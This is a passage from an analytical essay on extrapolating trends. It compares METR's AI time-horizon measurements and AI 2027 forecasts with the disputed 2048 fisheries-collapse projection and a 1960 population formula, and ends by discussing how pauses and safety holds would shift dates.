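METR had time horizons for 33 models on its original tasks and classed 17 of them as state of the art, whereas chance would give about four. METR's preference for testing notable models raises that count, but the size of the increase in horizon is much harder to explain away. The horizon doubled 13 times between GPT-2, at 2 seconds, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 289 minutes. For luck to produce that increase with 33 models, the typical error would have to be a factor of nearly 80. Gains from chance also slow as more models are tested, so another 33 would add only about a seventh of a doubling, while the measured horizon kept doubling every few months.

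Picking record-holders could still distort the most recent part of the line. If three companies have equally good models at the same time, the highest of the three results will be about 0.85 standard deviations too high on average, or 0.4 doublings with the usual error. For Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, the 95% interval implied an error nearly twice as large, which would make the excess 0.8 doublings. That increase in the excess would add a false rise of about 0.4 doublings, or six weeks of progress at four months per doubling. The real effect is probably smaller, because the models attempt the same tasks and so share some errors.

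### Steady progress that looks like acceleration

Chance can't explain the long rise in time horizons, but many dated AI forecasts depend on the stronger claim that the rise has sped up. The right null model for that claim has horizons doubling at a constant rate while only the tests change. METR's checks suggest several ways that growth could appear to accelerate under this model.

Changing the tasks can change the measured trend. In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. On the old set, the first version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 289 minutes, a gap of 5.7 doublings. On the new set, the same models had horizons of 3.5 and 320 minutes, a gap of 6.5 doublings. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and considered them an improvement overall. But a forecaster who used the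 doubling time since 2024 would have seen it fall from 109 days to 89 without any new progress in AI.

The way people write tasks may add to this. According to METR's January note, developers of AI tests mostly make tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. Such tasks can favour the next generation of models, even if the developers try to be fair.

The easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's scale, between 2 and 30 minutes, may also account for some of the fast growth after 2023. The best models crossed most of that stretch after GPT-4's release, and going from 3.5 to 30 minutes is about three doublings. The easy stretch would not explain fast growth beyond 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found the relationship close to METR's assumption.

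Long tasks are scarce, too. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on LessWrong, points out that only 14 of the original tasks took between one and four hours, the range that the best models had reached in 2025. Random errors in the human completion times hardly affect the long-run slope, because the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000. Consistent errors are a more serious possibility, raised by Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR. Most of the longest tasks have estimated times, and if the estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025. If the estimates were twice the true times, recent models' horizons would appear to have doubled one more time than they had. That error would be small compared with the total rise of 13 doublings, but it would account for a third of the growth in a year when the horizon doubled three times.

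### Near the top of the test

When a model can do nearly every task in a test set, it fails too rarely to show where its ability ends. Understanding AI noted that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest problems in METR's set, so nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

In this region, better performance can produce a shorter fitted horizon. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a researcher altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original curve was shallow because it had to fit a few odd failures on easy tasks. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and fell to 50% at a shorter task length.

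The same analysis also included other reasonable choices. The last column below shows each reduction as a delay in reaching any later threshold, assuming horizons double every four months.

| Change to the analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min | None |
| Count tasks longer than 8 hours as 8 hours | 10–15% lower | Less than a month |
| Use a different success curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 2.5 months |
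| Correct for random errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 2.6 months |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 h 11 min | 3 months |
| Leave out public tasks and correct for errors | 5 h 20 min | 4.7 months |

The correction for random errors matters because the longest task lengths on any noisy list are likely to be overestimates. The size of the correction is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. The drop after removing public tasks came almost entirely from a few RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems, and METR suspected that the drop only showed how much a few tasks can affect the result.

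None of these delays is large, but most of the changes affect older models much less, so they also make the trend less steep. If GPT-4 stays at 3.5 minutes and Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes, the rise between them shrinks from 7.7 doublings to 6.5, and the average doubling time for that period becomes nearly a fifth longer. METR found that results under reasonable choices generally stayed within its published intervals, and it still considered task selection the largest source of uncertainty.

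The selection of models also matters. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in January, partly because some were no longer available and others had been far behind the best. As of its May 2026 update, METR had published no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it warned readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. If a missing model would have set a record, the line stays too low until METR tests a successor, then jumps.

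The longer tasks in METR's November 2026 update give strong models more chances to fail, but the update also added more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Pooling such tasks with coding problems would probably shorten the measured horizons even if no model had changed. Forecasters can safely compare horizons from before and after the update only for models that METR has run on both the old and new task sets.

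## Checking how far the date depends on the curve

Froese, Stern-Pirlot and Kesner-Reyes defended the catch method, scored fisheries by the same 10% rule as Worm's group, and still arrived at a date 62 years later. In *Out of new stocks in 2020*, they fitted a straight line to the share of stocks in collapse each year from 1970 to 2003:

y = 8.501 + 0.6506x

where y is the percentage of stocks collapsed and x is the number of years since 1970. The line accounts for 98% of the variation in the data. Setting y to 100 gives x ≈ 140.6, or the year 2110.

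Their letter gave two reasons for the gap. A straight line does not steepen as a power curve does, and the larger sea areas can hide local collapses. Jaenike's straight line to 2114 helps to separate these effects because he kept the original data and regions. Changing only the curve made the date 66 years later. Changing the regions as well made it four years earlier, whereas hidden local collapses should have made it later still. However, the two lines start in different years, and so small a difference may mean nothing.

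The records up to 2003 were not enough to determine which curve to extend. From 1970 to 2003, the power curve and the line that reaches 100% in 2110 are always less than five percentage points apart. They put the share of fisheries collapsed at 32% and 30% in 2003, but at 102% and 59% in 2048. The line fits its data more closely, at 98% against 92%, but the two research groups used different counts over different periods, so the closer fit does not make the line the better guide.

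Froese and his co-authors thought Branch was "probably" right that some fisheries would survive 2048, but they considered the projected year less important than the continuing increase in collapses. That is reasonable when asking whether fishing needs to change, since both curves rise. It is less useful for deciding how quickly to act, because the share of collapsed stocks in 2030 would be 48% on one curve and 69% on the other. The increase also appears only in the catch data. Among assessed stocks, the share that were overexploited or collapsed by biomass had been falling since 1994.

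### Lines that reach 2018, 2020 or no date at all

The same letter extended a second line, through the number of new stocks that fleets began to fish each year:

y = 24.27 − 0.4761x

By this formula, the number of new stocks per year fell from about 24 in 1970 to 8 in 2004 and would reach zero around the end of 2020. The line accounts for only 48% of the variation, even though the method gave less weight to outliers. Yet the letter calls exhaustion in 2020 likely, and its title gives that date instead of 2110. Any downward-sloping straight line eventually reaches zero. If new stocks had instead declined by the same proportion each year, with the same values in 1970 and 2004, nearly five would still have appeared in 2020, and the number would never have reached zero.

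The 2018 date that Murawski and colleagues offered as an absurd result depends on the same choice. From 2004 to 2005, the share of US stocks that were overfished fell by two percentage points, or a fourteenth. If it kept falling by a fourteenth each year instead of by two points, 10% would still be overfished in 2018. The straight-line date is also very sensitive to the size of that one drop. A drop of one point a year gives 2031, and a drop of three gives 2014. Worm's group answered that of 74 American species assessed as overfished, only 3 had recovered and 34 were still subject to overfishing. Unlike two yearly percentages, those figures are some evidence on whether the improvement would last.

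Branch extrapolated the number of fisheries that had not collapsed instead of the share that had. If that number stayed at its plateau of about 5,600, the collapsed share could rise forever without reaching 100%. The share would reach 90% only if the records included about 50,000 collapsed fisheries, compared with roughly 2,300 in 2003. But the plateau lasts only while new and recovering fisheries replace the ones that collapse. If Froese and his co-authors were right that new stocks were running out, the number would fall unless more fisheries recovered. Neither extrapolation can show where the replacements would come from.

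| Forecast | Quantity extended | Curve | Variation explained | Years of data | Years beyond the data | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm and co-authors | Share of fisheries collapsed | Power curve | 92% | 54 | 45 | 2048 |
| Jaenike | The same share | Straight line | High | 40 | 111 | 2114 |
| Froese and co-authors | Share collapsed, larger areas | Straight line | 98% | 34 | 107 | 2110 |
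| Froese and co-authors | New stocks per year | Straight line | 48% | 35 | 16 | 2020 |
| Murawski and colleagues | Share of US stocks overfished | Straight line | All, with two points | 2 | 13 | 2018 |
| Branch | Number of fisheries not collapsed | Level | – | 19 | No limit | Never |

Hölker and colleagues object to extrapolating beyond the observations. Their objection applies more strongly to 2110, because the gap between the last observation and 2110 is more than three times as long as the period the data cover. It does not rule out short extrapolations. The power curve and the line to 2110 differ by less than six points in 2010, so a forecaster in 2003 could have given a usable estimate for 2010 without knowing which was right.

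### Doublings that stay the same length and doublings that shrink

METR's standard curve for AI time horizons assumes that every doubling takes the same time. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), which proposes a competing hypothesis, notes that this curve accounts for 98% of the variation among 15 leading models, which METR took as strong evidence of exponential growth. Froese and his co-authors also got 98% with a straight line, but neither figure is evidence about later years.

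Even assuming exponential growth, a forecaster must choose which years to take the rate from. A doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year. According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on LessWrong, the horizon has grown about tenfold a year since 2024. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing. It had not slowed by November 2026, when the reported doubling time was 3.6 months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also finds a clear acceleration on several measures. The acceleration seems to coincide with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and it may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify. It could be a single shift to a faster exponential, or the start of a period in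 which the growth rate itself keeps rising.

Suppose instead that growth is superexponential, with a first doubling of 6 months and each later one taking 10% less. The second then takes 5.4 months, the third 4.86 and the fourth 4.37. The total time for all of them is

S = 6 + 6 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.9<sup>2</sup> + …

If the first doubling takes 6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total time in months is S = 6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + …. Multiplying every term by 0.9 gives the same series without its first term, so 0.9S = S − 6 and S = 60. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 60 months. If every doubling took 6 months, only ten would fit, and the quantity would grow by a factor of 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024.

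The table adds a third possibility, a logistic curve that starts at almost the same pace but levels off at 100 times the starting value. Each column shows growth relative to the start.

| Months | Levelling off | Constant doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.9 | 4 | 4.3 |
| 24 | 14 | 16 | 29 |
| 36 | 39 | 64 | 415 |
| 48 | 72 | 256 | 40,000 |
| 54 | 84 | 512 | 3.8 million |
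| 60 | 91 | 1,024 | Infinite |

METR's measurements usually have an error of about a factor of two in each direction, so it would be impossible to distinguish these curves after one year and difficult after two.

The choice of curve affects a date more when the threshold is further away. If the first doubling takes 6 months, two doublings take 12 months at a constant rate and 11.4 months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, so a forecast of month-long tasks made in late 2026 hardly depends on the curve. Ten doublings take 60 months at a constant rate and 39 months with the same shortening. The date also depends on how quickly the doublings shorten. If T is the length of the first doubling and s the fraction by which each one shortens, the curve becomes infinite after a time T/s. With a first doubling of 6 months, that is 30 months for s = 20%, ten years for 5% and 50 years for 1%.

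### The curve in AI 2027

The AI 2027 forecasters gave a curve of this kind a 45% probability in their time-horizon method. They started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and assumed that the first doubling would take 4.5 months and each later one 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined this choice of curve in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

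With those numbers, the curve becomes infinite after 45 months, before the end of 2029. The starting horizon does not appear in T/s, so it has no effect on that date. titotal pointed out that even with a starting horizon of a nanosecond and a superhuman-coder threshold of a trillion years, the curve would still reach the threshold before 2030. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds in the whole simulation, which mixes several curves. The most likely date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The original model also had no uncertainty on the 10% and no explanation of where it came from.

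To show how little the data restrict the choice of curve, titotal fitted two superexponential curves to METR's results, each with three adjustable numbers. They fit almost equally well. One was the forecasters' type of curve, in which each doubling takes 8.4% less time than the one before, and it became infinite by 2030. The other gave a horizon of a few months in 2030. METR had only 11 data points then, and titotal agreed with its decision to fit nothing more complicated than an exponential.

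The critique ends with six curves that someone could defend using the same data, and titotal endorses none of them. The two thresholds are the 80% horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need.

| Curve | 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter, from the recent fast rate | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
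| Constant doubling at the 2024–2025 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Slow acceleration fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Constant doubling at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Levelling off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's. That difference moves the date by four years at METR's long-run rate, but by only about six months on the AI 2027 curve. People can at least argue about the threshold in terms of real work, but when a curve heads for infinity, the threshold has almost no effect on the date, which depends almost entirely on how quickly the doubling times shorten.

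Levelling curves have a different weakness, which is that the data do not show where the ceiling is until growth has clearly slowed. titotal chose the 10-hour ceiling arbitrarily. The forecasters faced the same problem with RE-Bench, where they wanted to know when AI would reach a score of 1.5, their estimate of the best human performance. When titotal fitted a logistic curve without restrictions, its ceiling was close to the scores that models already had. The forecasters had assumed a ceiling of 2.0 and reported that values from 1.75 to 2.25 made little difference. All of those values are above 1.5, and with a ceiling below it, such as 1.4, the curve would never have reached the target.

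### The forecasters' reply

The forecasters paid titotal $500 for finding errors but disagreed with most of the rest of the critique. In AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, they accepted that many lines fit the past data and wrote that this part of the critique would have suited their own blog. Correcting the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder in the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. One bug, in the code that estimated how much AI was speeding up AI research, accounted for nine months of the change.

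The forecasters kept the superexponential curve and decided they should have given it more weight. Their main argument, which METR's researchers had also made, concerns an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length. Such an AI would succeed at tasks that take a person a year, a century or more, so its time horizon would be infinite. A time horizon with a constant doubling time never becomes infinite, so if this AI ever arrives, the doubling time must shorten at some point. titotal found an infinite horizon unreasonable, since some tasks would take a person thousands of years. The forecasters answered that the AI needs only to match what people could do in that time, not to solve problems of unlimited difficulty.

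The answer is fair, but the argument does not show when the curve will bend, and a forecast for the next few years depends on that. The horizon could double at a constant rate for decades before the bend comes.

The second argument is about timing. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly requires more specialised knowledge, whereas going from a thousand years to two thousand mostly requires better planning and error correction. Those skills carry over from one long task to another, so the forecasters expect later doublings to be easier. To quantify this, Lifland estimated the relative difficulty of various jumps, then worked out what his estimates implied for the curve. Comparing jumps of hours with jumps of weeks implied that each doubling was 7% easier than the last, while comparing weeks with years implied 30%. The forecasters used 8%, because 30% fitted the past badly and seemed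 too aggressive compared with other trends. If each doubling took 7% less time than the last, starting from 6 months, the curve would reach infinity in about seven years. At 30%, it would take 20 months.

They also answered the nanosecond example by arguing that how fast the horizon doubles should depend on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. With the original 10% and 4.5 months, starting from 15 nanoseconds would then delay the date by about 160 years instead of leaving it unchanged. This fixes the problem in the example, but it doesn't help anyone choose the 10%.

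By August 2026 Lifland had doubled his probability of superexponential growth to about 90%, as he said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). That 90% includes curves on which each doubling needs 99% as much additional progress as the one before, which are exponential for practical purposes. He said the difficulty of setting the curve's shape was one of the two biggest limitations of the time-horizon approach. He also expected growth in chips and research staff to slow within a few years if AI had not automated much by then. That slowdown would make the horizon double more slowly in calendar time, even if each doubling required less progress than the last.

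### A population formula that became infinite in November 2026

One curve with an infinite value at a stated date has just passed that date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a partly humorous paper in *Science* about the growth of the world's population. They fitted a formula to 24 estimates running from the time of Christ to 1958:

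N = 179 billion / τ<sup>0.99</sup>

N is the number of people alive, and τ is the number of years left until Friday, 13 November 2026. N becomes infinite when τ reaches zero. Because the exponent is close to 1, the population doubles each time the remaining years halve, and each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. The doublings in AI 2027 shorten far more gradually, but both curves become infinite for the same reason.

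The formula matched the historical estimates with a typical error of 7%, and the three researchers gave the date a margin of five and a half years. The formula also did well for some time afterwards. In 1987 Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the date. *End of the world in 2026?* says the formula stopped matching the population around 2000 because it includes no limit on resources. For 2020 the formula gives about 27 billion people, more than three times the actual number.

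### What can justify a curve

A forecaster can justify extending a curve by explaining what produces its shape, or by showing that it predicted data it was not fitted to. The population formula had some support of both kinds. Its originators argued that people, unlike fruit flies in a milk bottle, communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can improve its living conditions and grow faster. The curve also predicted population successfully for more than thirty years after 1960.

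That success was weaker evidence for the formula than it looked, because a correct prediction supports a curve only against rivals that would have predicted something else. For three decades, ordinary exponential growth would have predicted nearly the same population. Growth of 2% a year from 3 billion people in 1960 gives 5.9 billion in 1994, while the formula gives 5.6 billion.

Forecasters can plan for this by naming a year when the candidate curves will differ by more than the measurement error. For collapsed fisheries, the power curve and the line to 2110 were almost ten percentage points apart by 2016. For the AI curves in the earlier table, the third year would be late enough, because a constant doubling time gives 64 by then and shrinking doubling times give 415.

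Running a model backwards is a quicker test, though a weaker one, because the forecasters already know the past when they choose the curve. When titotal extended AI 2027's curves into earlier years, the superexponential one matched METR's data poorly. AI Futures Project traced the mismatch largely to the bug in its code. The corrected curve matched much better, but the forecasters wrote that this was luck, since they had not run the test before publishing.

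An explanation is most useful if it covers the years beyond the data. The population researchers explained why growth might speed up, but their formula had no term for parents choosing smaller families, which they ended by recommending. Nobody in the 2048 dispute explained why the share of collapsed fisheries should rise with the elapsed time to the power of 1.9. A simple alternative, also an assumption, is that a fixed proportion of the surviving fisheries collapses each year. At the net rate of 1.7% that the power curve implies for 2003, 67% of fisheries would be in collapse in 2048, and the share would approach 100% without reaching it.

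Nguyen and Fithian cite Steinhardt's comparison of METR's chart with the Keeling curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Scientists know what raises carbon dioxide and can measure emissions separately, so they have grounds to extend that curve for a stated level of emissions. The forecasters behind the AI Futures Model try something similar by tying the time horizon to effective compute. But they also have to assume how the horizon responds to compute, and that assumption again involves choosing between exponential and superexponential growth.

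Researchers can test Lifland's explanation before any superhuman coder exists. If AI systems are getting better at long tasks in general, their success rates should fall less steeply as tasks get longer, and the logistic curves METR fits to each model should flatten. He told AXRP that this did not seem to be happening yet.

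## Checking what the forecast assumes about people's response

Extending any of the curves in the fisheries dispute assumes that people will keep fishing as they did in the years the curve covers. Forecasters usually write "if current trends continue", which can mean two things. If it means that the share of collapsed fisheries keeps following the curve, the projection can't be wrong, because a share that follows the curve reaches 100% when the curve does. The condition is useful only if it concerns something else, such as how hard people fish, which researchers can measure separately to find out whether the condition still holds.

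The calculation behind 2048 contained no measure of fishing pressure. Worm supplied one three years later, working with Hilborn.

### A radio debate and a shared database

*Pacific Standard*'s *Can This Fishery Be Saved?* reports that in the month the 2048 paper came out, Hilborn published an essay accusing *Science* and *Nature* of choosing fisheries papers for their publicity value. Late in 2006, Hilborn and Worm appeared on *On Point*, a US public radio programme. Worm told the journalist Tim Bousquet that they realised on air that they agreed on more than it had first seemed. They decided to pool their data, and a research centre in Santa Barbara, California, gave them a neutral place to work. A group of 21 ecologists, fisheries scientists, economists and modellers worked on the project for two years.

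*Rebuilding Global Fisheries* combined stock assessments, research trawl surveys, catch records and ecosystem models. For ten large marine ecosystems, Worm and colleagues compared the actual exploitation rate (the share of biomass caught each year), averaged over 4 to 20 assessed stocks, with the rate that would give the largest total catch across all species. The rate for the largest catch averaged 16%. Keeping collapses below 10% of species would have required a lower rate, about 4%.

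Until the 1990s, fleets in six of the ten ecosystems fished well above the target rate. People then reduced fishing pressure substantially in five of the ten: Iceland, Newfoundland–Labrador, the northeastern United States, southeastern Australia and the California Current off the US West Coast. Those five, along with the eastern Bering Sea and New Zealand, brought the number of ecosystems fished at or below the target rate to seven.

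The stocks were in worse shape than the trend in fishing suggests. Of the 166 stocks with data on both biomass and exploitation rate, 63% were below the biomass that gives the maximum sustainable yield.

| Biomass | Current fishing | Share of the 166 stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Below B<sub>MSY</sub> | Light enough for the stock to rebuild | 28% |
| Below B<sub>MSY</sub> | Too heavy | 35% |
| At or above B<sub>MSY</sub> | Light or heavy | 37% |

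In 2007, 14% of assessed stocks were collapsed, as measured by biomass, and the share was still rising. It was above 60% in eastern Canada and above 25% in the northeastern United States. Collapses can increase while fishing pressure falls, because depleted stocks may take decades to recover. Fishing at the rate that gives the largest total catch also leaves vulnerable species collapsed, and Worm estimates that these could make up as much as a third of all stocks. A forecaster who watched only the collapsed share could miss a change in people's behaviour for years.

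### What remained of the 2006 picture

The joint study gave no year for a global collapse and counted collapses by biomass instead of catch. In effect, it dropped the two parts of the 2006 paper that critics had attacked most, although it did not call the 2006 calculation wrong. The share of stocks it counted as collapsed was half the 29% that the 2006 paper had reported for 2003 using catch, but the two figures cover different sets of stocks.

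Worm still defended the direction of the trend, saying that the increase in collapses from the earlier paper "still persists", as Harris (2009) reported for US public radio in *Imperiled Fisheries Make A Comeback, Study Shows*. But the direction depends on what one counts. In Branch and colleagues' data, the combined share of overexploited and collapsed stocks had been falling since 1994.

The joint study gave much better evidence for the 2006 paper's claim that the trends were reversible. Whole ecosystems had now reduced fishing, and biomass had risen above its long-term average in Iceland, the northeastern United States and the California Current. The study also found that fishing could be reduced without losing much food. In a model of the fish on Georges Bank, fleets could take anything from 25% to 60% of the biomass each year and still land at least 90% of the largest possible catch.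 Almost half of the species collapsed at 60%, and far fewer did at 25%.

Like most evidence from assessed stocks, this good news came mainly from industrial fisheries in rich countries. The ecosystems that Worm and colleagues examined supplied less than a quarter of the world's catch, and less than half of that share came from ecosystems that were rebuilding or only lightly to moderately fished. The study therefore showed that people could change the trend and that some had, but not that most fleets were doing so.

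Readers could still see the result as a victory for either side. Dalhousie University's press release *Détente on the ocean leads to new hope for fisheries* (2009) concluded that both sides had been right. Bousquet wrote that Worm's "dire 2006 warnings were correct" and that good management had turned some fisheries around. That may be true, but people could say the same after any forecast of a disaster that didn't happen. Judging whether a warning worked requires knowing what people did because of it.

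### A law signed ten weeks after the paper

On 12 January 2007, ten weeks after the paper appeared, President George W. Bush signed amendments to the Magnuson-Stevens Act, the main law on fishing in US federal waters. Their timing makes them look at first like a response to the 2048 date. The amendments required yearly catch limits by 2010 for fisheries where overfishing was occurring and by 2011 for all others. Managers largely met the deadline. *Historic Milestone in Fisheries Management Achieved* (2012), by NOAA Fisheries, part of the US government's ocean and weather agency, reported that all but a few of the limits were in place and the rest were due in time for the 2012 season.

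The history of the law suggests otherwise. The requirements to end overfishing and rebuild depleted stocks date from 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ending Overfishing and Rebuilding Fish Stocks in U.S. Federal Waters*. Bush set out a plan for faster progress in 2004. According to a NOAA fact sheet, the agency then worked with Congress to get its priorities into the bill.

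| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| From the 1990s | Fishing pressure falls in five of the ten ecosystems studied in 2009 |
| 1996 | Congress requires managers to end overfishing and rebuild depleted stocks |
| 2004 | Bush's Ocean Action Plan; NOAA begins work with Congress on the new bill |
| 3 November 2006 | *Science* publishes the 2048 projection |
| 12 January 2007 | Bush signs the law on catch limits |
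| End of 2011 | Deadline for catch limits in all federal fisheries |

The 2048 paper can't have prompted a plan from 2004. It may have won the bill some votes at the end, but these accounts contain no evidence that it did. The law's history supports Hilborn's objection about well-managed countries, since the United States was already tightening its rules when the paper came out. When a response is already under way, a forecaster should include it in the forecast instead of treating it later as a surprise.

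### How to tell a heeded warning from a wrong forecast

If most of the world's fisheries are in reasonable shape in 2048, either people heeded the warning or the forecast was wrong from the beginning. These two possibilities would leave different evidence, most of which researchers can check long before 2048.

| Evidence | If people heeded the warning | If the forecast was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing pressure | Falls after 2006, or falls faster than before | Was already falling, or stays high without the projected collapses |
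| Regions that changed nothing | Follow the projected curve | Stay well below it |
| Records of decisions | Officials acted because of the projection | Officials acted for older reasons |

The timing is evidence against giving the 2006 paper the credit. Fishing pressure had been falling in the five ecosystems since the 1990s, and Hilborn told Pacific Standard that fisheries agencies had worked hard throughout the 1990s and 2000s to reduce it. Earlier warnings might deserve some credit, since Hilborn complained of a long series of papers about declining fisheries, which agencies could have read. Showing that the 2006 paper added anything would require evidence that fishing pressure fell faster after 2006 than before.

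People seem to respond more to actual collapses than to projected ones. Worm and colleagues wrote that most rebuilding starts only after drastic evidence of overfishing, and that only Alaska and New Zealand seemed to have acted earlier. Newfoundland–Labrador is among the five ecosystems where fishing pressure fell, but according to Dalhousie University, little had been done in eastern Canada to prevent the collapse of stocks such as cod. The collapse caused the drop in fishing there, so the drop isn't evidence that people heeded a warning.

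Comparing places that acted with places that did not is a stronger test, because both are exposed to the same fish prices and much the same weather. On the coral reefs of Kenya, some fishing communities removed beach seines, nets that catch almost everything in their path. Others removed the nets and had a closed area nearby, and a third group had no restrictions. Between 1996 and 2006, fishers' incomes rose steeply in the places with restrictions, and most in those with both measures. This is good evidence that the measures worked, though they were not a response to the 2048 projection.

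Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret because countries that limit fishing also differ in other ways. Worm and colleagues said they could not tell from their data why some regions had avoided overfishing. They suggested that Alaska and New Zealand may have benefited from abundant fish, few people and little interference from foreign fleets.

As richer countries restricted fishing, some of their fleets also moved to the waters off Africa, so the restrictions may have made things worse in the places used for comparison. Suppose two regions have 100 boats each. If one cuts its fleet to 60 and the other 40 boats move to the second region, the second has 140. The restrictions would look very successful in a comparison of the two, because the regulated region has 80 fewer boats, but there are still 200 boats in total and the world's fishing pressure hasn't changed.

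Worm and colleagues suggested in their 2007 technical reply that the projection could serve as a benchmark for conservation. A collapsed share below the curve would then count in favour of the measures taken, but only if the curve shows what would have happened without them. For 2016 the power curve gives 48%, while the straight line that Froese and his co-authors fitted gives 38%. If the observed share had been 38%, conservation would appear to have prevented ten percentage points of collapse when judged against the power curve, and none when judged against the straight line. The bias in the original scoring rule makes the problem worse, because an overly pessimistic benchmark makes almost any policy look effective.

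A date can also weaken the response it is meant to produce. Worm told Dalhousie University that he did not want to spread complacency but also worried about people who think the situation is hopeless. Someone who thinks fisheries will collapse by 2048 whatever people do has less reason to support a catch limit than someone who thinks they will collapse if fishing continues unchanged.

### When the response speeds up the trend

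In fisheries, the responses that could have made the projection wrong would all have slowed the rise in collapses. AI forecasts have to allow for responses that speed up progress as well as those that slow it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. In such a process, better models do more of the research, which produces better models sooner.

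A recent trend already reflects the help that AI gives now, so a forecaster who extends the trend and adds a speedup for that help counts it twice. The trend does not include any growth in that help, which is why the AI Futures Project models that growth separately.

The faster growth in time horizons since 2024 probably had causes other than AI's help, such as reasoning models, even if AI's own contribution is now large. In January 2026, well before the summer to which Amodei dates the change, METR already put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or about three months. If the 1.7-fold speedup that Lifland and colleagues estimated applied to time horizons, a doubling that now takes 3.6 months would take 6.1 months without AI's help. That is close to METR's long-run doubling time of about 6.5 months, so AI's help would explain almost all of the acceleration. But the 1.7 describes progress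 at one company in late 2026, and Amodei may have had unreleased models in mind.

Competition can speed up the trend as well. Amodei (2026) acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that his company's position at the front gives it more influence over the safety practices of others but also accelerates the field. A forecast of rapid progress may also accelerate the field if it persuades investors and rival companies to spend more. It would then help bring about what it predicts, unlike a successful warning, which prevents the outcome it predicts.

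### Safety holds and speed limits

Companies have also started to hold models back. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

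A hold on releases affects measured AI progress more than actual progress. METR's November update by Kinniment and colleagues covers public models, so a model kept inside a company doesn't appear on the chart, even if its developers are using it for research. Faisal writes that the model with the lowest loss on the curve Anthropic published in December had been deployed only internally. Similarly, catch limits kept landings of canary rockfish low while the fish recovered.

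Delaying training goes further, because the stronger model does not yet exist. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work, and moved more than 100 technical staff to safety projects. The company may extend the delay. But its smaller experiments continue, and Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time, though far from all of it.

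*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That closeness makes the pause matter less to a forecast about the whole industry. METR's main trend line follows record-holding models from any company, so it hardly moves if a rival releases a model of similar strength during the delay.

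The table shows how different responses would change the dates calculated earlier from a 40-hour horizon on 20 November 2026. The pause is assumed to stop all progress at every company for six weeks, far more than Anthropic's delay does.

| Response | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AI's help stays as it is; doublings take 3.6 months | July 2027 | July 2028 |
| Every company pauses for six weeks | August 2027 | September 2028 |
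| AI's help disappears; doublings take 6.1 months | December 2027 | October 2029 |
| AI's help grows; doublings take 1.8 months | March 2027 | September 2027 |

A single pause delays both dates by six weeks. A lasting change in the rate shifts a date more the further away the threshold is. For long-range forecasts, it is therefore more useful to know whether AI's help will grow than whether one company will delay one model.

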